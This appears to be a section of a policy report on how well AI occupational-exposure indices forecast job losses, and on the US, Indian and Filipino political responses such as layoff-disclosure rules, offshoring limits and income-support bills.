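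If half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared and nobody who held one found other work, those jobs would have to make up at least an eighth of all employment for unemployment to rise from 4% to 10%, and at least a third for it to reach 20%. Workers under 30 hold only about a quarter of American jobs, many of them in shops and restaurants. Unemployment of 20%, the upper end of Amodei's range, therefore implies heavy losses among experienced workers as well, and so far their employment in exposed occupations has held up.

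The warning has until 2030 to come true. Altman's retreat from similar predictions doesn't settle what will happen over the next few years.

#### The panels: AI progress and delay

The economists' forecasts depend heavily on how fast they are asked to assume AI will progress. According to the human resources news site HCAMag, they expect 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050 if progress is slow, 57% if it is moderate and 55% if it is rapid. One percentage point is about 2.76 million people, so the gap between slow and rapid progress is almost 12 million. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, they attributed only about half of the fall in participation, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

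In the economists' rapid scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms all software engineers and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. The economists still expected unemployment of only about 6%. Some explained their moderate growth forecasts by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. If AI spreads faster than those technologies did, the forecast will probably be too optimistic about jobs. The economists' 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 is also wide, from 45.5% to 61%.

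Metaculus users' median forecast for employment in 2035 is about seven percentage points below the BLS trend, or roughly 12 million fewer jobs. Metaculus treats the BLS projection as what would happen with little or no AI, and attributes most of the difference to AI. But BLS already accounts for AI in its projections for some occupations.

Metaculus users also depart from exposure scores for some jobs. They expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs, despite high exposure, because parents and schools want a person in the classroom. They expect robots to replace some warehouse workers by 2035, although warehouse work scores low on exposure. The community's past forecasts have been well calibrated, meaning that events it rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. But Metaculus acknowledges that these questions take longer to resolve than its usual ones, so that record is weaker evidence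 here.

### A fair test for an index

In a fair test, an exposure index should rank occupations correctly, and a forecast of job losses based on it should also correctly predict when the losses happen, how large they are, and whether employers dismiss people or hire fewer.

The results also have to be better than a forecast from past trends. Suppose an occupation has been shrinking by 2% a year, and a new index rates it as highly exposed. If employment is 18% lower ten years later, the index looks accurate, but the old trend alone would have predicted the same fall. Researchers can check for this by estimating

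later growth = a + b × earlier growth + c × exposure + error

on data from after the index appeared. If c is close to zero, exposure adds nothing to the trend. If it is clearly negative, the index has at least helped to rank occupations.

The table applies the test to three of the methods. The entries are rough judgments.

| Method | Order of occupations | Timing | Size | Type of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
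| Blinder's scores | No link to job growth | Little loss after ten years | Far too large if read as job losses | Missed remote work in the US |
| BLS projections | Good, slightly better than trends | Ten-year change only | Too small by a factor of two to three | Not covered |
| Exposure ratings from 2023 | Useful for young workers, not for older ones | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The 2023 ratings rank occupations more accurately than Blinder's scores. Young workers' employment later fell in the occupations rated as exposed, and the fall doesn't look like the continuation of an old trend. But the ratings don't predict when employers would act, how many jobs would be lost, or that the change would come mainly through reduced hiring.

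Ten-year forecasts are hard to test because the official list of occupations changes. Between 2006 and 2016, a revision made 81 of 840 occupations impossible to compare. For its 2012–22 evaluation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared only occupations whose codes matched one to one, and it changed its method for the next round. The occupations that drop out are often ones that technology has created or reshaped.

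### Has AI become too fast for the old record?

The best reply to sceptics is that past forecasts concerned much weaker technology. Extrapolating trends worked well for BLS because, as Massenkoff explained, employment has historically changed slowly. If AI now changes work faster, extrapolation could fail badly despite its good record.

AI is already close to one of the economists' markers for 2030. They gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario in which AI can by then complete coding tasks that take a person five days. METR's time horizon for the best public models is up to 27 hours, and if it kept doubling at its recent pace, it would reach 40 hours, or five working days, in early 2027. The scenario also requires household robots and high-quality novels written by AI, so it has not been fully met. But the survey closed in February 2026, and economists who saw today's models might well give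 faster progress a higher probability.

The reply is strongest on timing. Gupta and Kumar describe automation forecasts as "directionally right but temporally wrong", and faster progress could bring forward the losses that earlier forecasters expected too soon. Their own calculation shows how uncertain the speed of adoption is. For San Francisco, they set the growth rate of the adoption curve at 0.85, between a lower bound of 0.25 from a McKinsey survey and an upper bound of about 2.1 from a Gartner projection. Adoption would take about 18 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling at the lower bound, about five years at their chosen rate, and about two years at the upper bound.

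Blinder's case remains an objection despite faster progress. The technology he anticipated arrived, but companies used it in a way he hadn't expected. A more capable AI system makes it more likely that a firm can automate a task, but the firm still decides whether to cut staff, take on more work or change the job. Forecasters have to predict those decisions too, and a higher score on a coding test is little help with that.

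One Metaculus forecaster expects new companies built around AI to displace older ones over several years, and another thinks the heaviest users of AI may pressure competitors to follow. In industries where that displacement happens, surveys of established firms would understate future job losses, because the firms that cause them may not exist yet.

### Would newer scores help?

Exposure scores from 2023 describe AI as it was then, a limitation Anthropic's researchers acknowledge in the ratings for their own index. Re-estimating an index regularly would correct this. It would help most with timing, because updated scores can rise when new capabilities such as agents arrive.

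Dominski and colleagues built their four-stage index for this purpose. The increase in an occupation's score is closely related to how many of its workers say they use AI. But the 2023 scores were just as good as the later ones at identifying the occupations where young workers lost ground, so updating hasn't yet improved the ranking much. At the usual δ of 0.5, the 2026 ratings by Mouchel and colleagues also rank occupations much as the 2023 benchmark does.

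The level of the exposure scores has changed far more than their order. Dominski and colleagues' average score nearly quadrupled, and converting that rise directly into job losses would have predicted a collapse in employment that didn't happen.

Updating exposure scores also creates a measurement problem. Dominski and colleagues cite research showing that the scores differ substantially depending on which language model produces them. If a publisher switches to a new model every year, scores can rise because the new model rates more generously, even if AI has not become more capable. Dominski and colleagues avoid this by having the same models rate the same subtasks at all four stages.

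That solution may give the index the benefit of hindsight, because the models that rated the chatbots of 2023 were trained later, on text that may well describe what those chatbots turned out to do. A good match with past employment therefore doesn't prove that the index would have worked as a forecast at the time. Researchers could settle this by publishing each edition of the index, leaving it unchanged and testing it against employment several years later.

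Better scores also leave out demand, wages and employers' choices, which drive most of the differences between the forecasts above. A more promising approach is to ask forecasters to vary one assumption at a time. Metaculus has asked its users what would happen to employment if AI stayed at roughly its 2026 level, and plans to publish the comparison with its main forecast. The difference between the two would show how many of the expected losses depend on further progress and could not come from the AI that firms already have.

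## What political pressure follows from AI job losses and from forecasts of them?

Political pressure over AI and jobs has grown much faster than the job losses economists can measure. In the United States, it has produced four kinds of proposal: rules that make employers disclose AI's role in layoffs, limits on offshoring, taxes and income support, and limits on AI development. Three states have passed disclosure rules. Most of the other proposals are still bills or draft rules.

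### Public fears and announced layoffs

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the pollster's summary of an AP-NORC survey, reports that about eight in ten American adults say it is very or extremely important for the government to protect workers as AI develops. About as many want the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast and 8% too slow. Slightly fewer than half rate competition with China as very or extremely important, although it is President Trump's main argument against slowing down.

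Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds that 66% of respondents, including 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, want more regulation, up six points since December 2025. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most people want to slow AI down but not stop it, and many worry that it will take jobs. Democrats and Republicans differ more on how serious the danger is. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

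Questions like these let respondents call both worker protection and economic growth very important without choosing between them. Navigator Research's respondents still put AI behind inflation and the economy.

Americans also expect far more job losses than employers have announced. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all the cuts they announced, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites these figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. The United States has about 160 million workers, so at this pace roughly 0.2% of them would lose a job to AI over two years. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, the average worker put the chance at 20%, about a hundred times higher. Announcements miss small employers and people who were never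 hired, but these omissions probably don't explain such a large gap.

### Disclosing AI's role in layoffs

The US federal WARN Act and similar state laws already require larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. In 2025, New York's labour department began asking whether AI was a reason for the cuts, and no employer said yes in the first year. If AI-related cuts were spread across the country in proportion to jobs, New York would account for around 8,500 of this year's total.

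A company has an incentive to tell investors that AI made a team redundant, because it makes the company look efficient, but less incentive to say so on a government form, because unions and lawyers can use the record. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, says the state hasn't made clear what counts as an AI layoff or whether employers have to answer.

Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026. California's SB 951, signed in September and effective in July 2027, goes furthest. It will require employers to tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The state will also publish quarterly totals of jobs lost to technology and study AI's effect on hiring.

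Neither of the two main proposals in Congress has become law. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require disclosure in mass layoffs and add questions about AI to federal surveys, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

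Layoff notices would miss most of the effect researchers have found so far, because a firm doesn't have to file one when it only hires fewer young people. At a Senate hearing in July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center proposed adding workers' occupations to the wage records employers already submit, and linking business surveys on AI use to firms' hiring and pay. Researchers could then compare, for example, the number of junior claims clerks at insurers that adopted AI with the number at insurers that did not, without relying on employers' accounts of their own motives.

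### Limits on offshoring

The Keep Call Centers in America Act is one of three American proposals that would discourage companies from sending service work abroad. It would require companies to give 120 days' notice before moving call-centre work overseas, according to congress.wiki. Agents would have to say if they are outside the United States, companies would have to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI, and customers could demand a person in the United States. The last action listed in wtfvote.us' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* is the bill's referral to a Senate committee in July 2025.

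The HIRE Act would put a 25% tax on payments to foreign suppliers for services that benefit American consumers, even indirectly. Republican senator Bernie Moreno introduced it in September 2025. An attempt to pass it by unanimous consent failed, according to McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments*.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and cable companies, is the furthest along. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to seek comments on rules that would let customers transfer to an agent in the United States, keep some sensitive calls in the country, and require agents to be proficient in American Standard English. It also raised the possibility of capping the share of calls answered abroad. The 30% cap being quoted is only an illustration, according to Cooley's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Rules on Foreign Call Centers* (2026). The rules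 would cover only communications providers (FCC, 2026), so banks, airlines and shops could keep using call centres in Manila.

These measures could speed up automation. Philippine contact centres and back offices take in about $20,100 per worker a year, and a 25% tax would raise the client's cost to about $25,100. That is still far below the roughly $40,000 that a typical American agent earns, so the tax alone would rarely bring the job back to the United States. But it could make AI cheaper than the offshore agent. If the agent costs $2.40 per query and AI costs $2.80, for example, the tax would raise the agent's cost to $3.00. Payments to an American AI company would not be taxed, because the bill covers only foreign suppliers.

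A cap on calls answered abroad has the same weakness. Suppose foreign agents answer 6,000 of a phone company's 10,000 daily calls, and agents in the United States answer the rest. To meet a 30% cap, the company could have AI take over 3,000 of the foreign calls. If the FCC left AI-handled calls out of the total, AI would have to take over about 4,300. Either way, the company would meet the cap without hiring any Americans.

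The Communications Workers of America, a large union, makes a similar criticism in Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers*. It says AI agents threaten call-centre jobs as much as offshoring does, and wants customers to have a right to a human representative. The Keep Call Centers bill includes that right, but the FCC's proposals do not.

### Taxes and income support

Democratic senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October 2026 that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Because benefits would depend on the jobless rate, officials would not have to decide whether AI caused any particular layoff. By contrast, Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lost jobs because of foreign trade, required groups of workers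 to establish that trade had contributed to their layoffs. Proving the same about AI would be harder, since a firm can cut staff because of AI, weak demand and high interest rates at once.

A bill from Democratic senator Mark Kelly would tax the companies that benefit most from AI and put the money into a trust fund for training, paid work experience and a stronger safety net (Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). The Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers support it. So does Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, according to a list of endorsements in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

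The table compares how the measures would treat a firm that stops hiring beginners but dismisses nobody. The last column is a judgment based on what each measure covers.

| Measure | What triggers it | Effect if a firm only stops hiring |
|---|---|---|
| State layoff notices | A mass layoff | None |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Reports from employers | Possibly recorded, since a House sponsor says the data will cover changes in hiring |
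| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Regular federal surveys | Partly recorded |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Moving calls abroad | None |
| HIRE Act | Paying a foreign supplier | None |
| Wyden's benefits bill | A jump in unemployment | Little, since first-time jobseekers usually don't qualify for benefits |
| Kelly's trust fund | A tax on companies | Could help, since the fund also supports jobseekers |

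### Responses in India and the Philippines

Indian and Filipino workers have no vote on these measures, so they depend on their governments and industry bodies to lobby in Washington.

In the Philippines, most of the effort has gone into resisting American restrictions. In October 2025 a legislator filed a resolution urging the government to seek exemptions for American outsourcing firms operating there (BusinessWorld, *House resolution seeks US talks to discuss call center reshoring*, 2025). In May 2026 IBPAP, the American Chamber of Commerce of the Philippines and others signed a joint paper opposing the FCC's plan, as Collado-Buaron reports in *Philippine BPO Sector Braces*. IBPAP has also formed a coalition with banks, property developers and investment agencies to attract companies from outside the United States (Newsbytes.PH, *IBPAP forms coalition to seek new investors beyond US market*,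 2026).

IBPAP treats AI more as something to adopt than to resist. Its president, Jack Madrid, said in September that the industry's strategy had moved from adding headcount to building AI skills and higher-value services, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). That strategy suits the companies but does little for call-centre agents who can't move into the new work. The labour-rights group CTUHR takes the agents' side in *US call center bill a threat to Pinoy BPO employees*, which presents AI and American protectionism as threats to the same jobs and calls on the government to prepare.

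Unions have few members in India's IT industry, but two groups challenged the job cuts at TCS, without stopping them. KITU, a union of IT workers in Karnataka, complained to the state's labour department, and NITES, an employees' group, asked the national labour ministry to intervene.

American immigration policy then overtook AI as the industry's main political problem. On 8 October 2026 the Trump administration suspended six outsourcing companies, including Infosys, Tata, Wipro and HCL, from the labour certification that employers usually need to sponsor a worker for a green card. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *US green card freeze could push more technology work to India*, counts eight. According to IANS's *Vance targets foreign IT outsourcing firms* (2026), Vice President JD Vance accused outsourcing firms of complicity in visa fraud and said that workers they bring in earn $48,000 less than comparable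 Americans.

The Indian trade think tank GTRI expects the restrictions to spread to temporary H-1B visas and to outsourcing itself (Deccan Chronicle, *US Move Against IT Firms Signals Protectionist Shift, Risks India’s Exports*, 2026). Karnataka's IT minister, Priyank Kharge, also sees an opportunity, predicting that American companies will move research, engineering and AI work to their own offices in India (Kumar, *US PERM Suspension Could Boost India's IT Sector, GCCs Despite Outsourcing Risks*). An engineer who can't get a green card can still write software in Bengaluru, so the measure may increase the offshoring that its supporters oppose.

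Even bills that fail can do damage. Experts quoted in Outlook Business' *Not the Tax, but the Turmoil* thought Congress was unlikely to pass the HIRE Act, but said the uncertainty around it was a bigger problem than its proposed tax.

### How robots and imports moved votes

Earlier economic shocks have changed elections. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues compared American local labour markets that faced more and less competition from Chinese imports between 2000 and 2016. Republicans gained presidential votes in the more exposed places. Exposed majority-white counties became more likely to elect a conservative Republican to Congress, and exposed majority-minority counties became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. In a related note, the researchers calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 election if the market share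 of Chinese imports had grown half as fast.

Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen drew a similar conclusion about robots in *Political Machinery* (2018). They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Clinton if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election. Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a point of the vote would have changed the result. The two calculations are evidence that imports and robots each mattered, but they don't show which mattered more.

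There is similar evidence from Europe. In *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that support for leaving the European Union was about two percentage points higher in British regions where the shock from Chinese imports was one standard deviation larger. With Massimo Anelli, they later found that voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 were more likely to support the radical right if they were more exposed to robots.

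That later study, *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), uses a method that is useful for AI too. It uses earlier employment patterns to estimate which occupation each person would probably have had before robots spread, then multiplies that occupation's automation score by the pace of robot adoption in the person's country. If it had used current occupations instead, a machinist who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would look unexposed. A poll that sorts people by the AI exposure of their present jobs would have the same flaw, and would miss the voters whom AI had already affected most.

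In these cases voters reacted to losses that had already happened, often concentrated in particular towns, and many turned to parties that promised to restrict trade or immigration. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang tested whether a forecast alone has a similar effect. In three survey experiments, she told American workers about the present and future effects of automation on jobs. This convinced them that automation threatens American jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

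Zhang's experiments predate ChatGPT, and her results on welfare, immigration and trade don't show whether job forecasts raise support for regulating AI. A new experiment could randomly assign people to see a forecast of job losses, a warning about loss of control over AI, or neither, and then ask whether they support specific AI rules.

### Who the exposed workers are as voters

Factory workers hit by imports often lived in the same towns, and some of those towns were in closely contested states. Workers with high AI exposure are spread across offices nationwide, and many are graduates in large cities. American cities mostly vote Democratic by wide margins, so a two-point shift there would change few election results. But graduates vote at higher rates than other people and are well placed to get attention from journalists and politicians, so they may influence what politicians discuss more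 than who wins.

Many exposed workers have good prospects if they lose their jobs. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of how well workers in 356 occupations could move to another job. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median for adaptability. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, have high exposure and low capacity to adapt, and they are concentrated in clerical and administrative work.

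Those 6.1 million people have the strongest case for receiving help, but probably less political influence than the programmers and analysts who share their exposure score. Receptionists and claims clerks work for thousands of employers, and firms can cut their jobs without a plant closure, by not replacing people who leave. Call-centre unions are an exception, though their campaign began over offshoring and expanded to AI later.

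In India, jobs in the ILO's two highest exposure classes make up about 4% of all employment and 17% of graduate employment. Kaibalyapati Mishra (2026), in *The Privilege of Exposure*, combined three exposure indices with the 2025 labour force survey and compared graduates by caste. Graduates from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, whom India's constitution specifically protects because of historic discrimination, were 0.24 to 0.37 standard deviations less exposed than upper-caste graduates in the same district.

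Part of the gap comes from graduates who don't do office work. About 25% of Scheduled Caste graduates and 32% of Scheduled Tribe graduates work in farming or in elementary jobs such as construction labour, compared with 12% of upper-caste graduates. The rest comes from differences within white-collar work. Software developers make up 5.3% of employed upper-caste graduates and 2.1% of Scheduled Caste graduates.

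Mishra expects AI to widen the caste gap in earnings, because graduates in more exposed occupations earn more. On two of the three indices, an extra standard deviation of exposure is associated with about 20% higher pay. On the third, the ILO's, pay rises with exposure up to about one standard deviation above average and then falls, because clerical jobs score highest.

The prediction holds only if AI raises pay in exposed jobs. If it displaces software developers instead, the gap could narrow because upper-caste graduates would earn less, while construction workers would earn no more. In either case, an Indian campaign to protect exposed workers would mostly represent people who are already better off. IT workers are also concentrated in a few cities such as Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Pune, so they have some influence in state politics but little in national elections.

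### Do job fears lead to limits on AI itself?

Demands to limit AI development have followed safety warnings more closely than layoffs. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill. Ortutay and Sanders connect the public mood that autumn with fears that powerful models could escape human control, and with calls from AI companies' own leaders for a slowdown. Challenger describes the three months before November as quiet ones for layoffs blamed on AI. If visible layoffs were the main driver, demands for limits should have eased in September and October, but they were strong.

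Other proposals to limit AI aren't based on job losses either. On the same day in October, a House Democrat put forward draft legislation to help people sue AI developers for harm, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for "catastrophic" risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Forecasts of job losses have had more influence on labour bills. Hawley argued for the Clarity Act by saying that experts project unemployment of 10 to 20% within five years, the same range and period as in Amodei's warning. That warning didn't come from a model, but Hawley's co-sponsors could defend the bill without it, since a law that only collects data is worth having even if the experts are wrong.

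Job fears may help safety legislation by widening its support. Hawley backs bills on both AI safety and job losses, and the public rates protecting workers and keeping AI under human control as almost equally important. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. Language models can do little of his work, so an exposure index like that of Eloundou and colleagues would be a poor way to identify him as a potential supporter of AI regulation.

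But disclosure rules, retraining and longer benefits address the worry about jobs without slowing AI down, and AI companies have good reason to prefer them to limits on training new models. Kelly's fund could even give its beneficiaries an interest in the industry's growth, because its tax on companies that profit from AI would raise more money as their profits grew. The available evidence suggests that pressure over jobs mostly leads to changes in labour and trade policy. Large, visible job losses among experienced workers could change that, but no country has had them yet.

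### Should governments act on uncertain scores?

The case for acting early rests on what happened with imports, when help reached many workers years after they lost their jobs. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who supports Kelly's bill, says he saw the same delay while building internet platforms. Exposure scores are available before the losses, and the 2023 ratings identified the occupations where young Americans later fared worse. A government that waits for statistically clear losses in total employment may let several years pass in which young people struggle to find a first job.

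Relying on exposure scores could also direct help to the wrong people. If a government divided $10 billion equally among the most exposed quarter of American workers, each would get about $270, and 71% of the money would go to people in occupations where workers are relatively able to adapt. If it gave the money only to the 6.1 million workers with high exposure and low capacity to adapt, each would get about $1,640. The choice of index also affects how aid is distributed, as Yin and Ogut's simulated retraining fund showed.

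Another problem with retraining is that it requires guessing which jobs will remain. A programme that moved clerks into entry-level programming in 2022 would have prepared them for one of the most exposed occupations. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked senators at the July hearing to agree on standard definitions first, so that measures of AI's effects can be compared.

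How accurate an exposure score needs to be depends on how much harm an error would do. A labour department that uses the scores to decide which occupations to survey more often risks wasting a few interviews, but one that uses them to decide who gets money risks giving it to a well-paid analyst and leaving a claims clerk without help. Unemployment benefits avoid this mistake because they go to people who have lost their jobs, whatever the cause, but they usually exclude people who have never been hired. Young people looking for a first job therefore need separate support. The scores can help governments choose where to look for them, provided officials check the scores against hiring records before spending the money.
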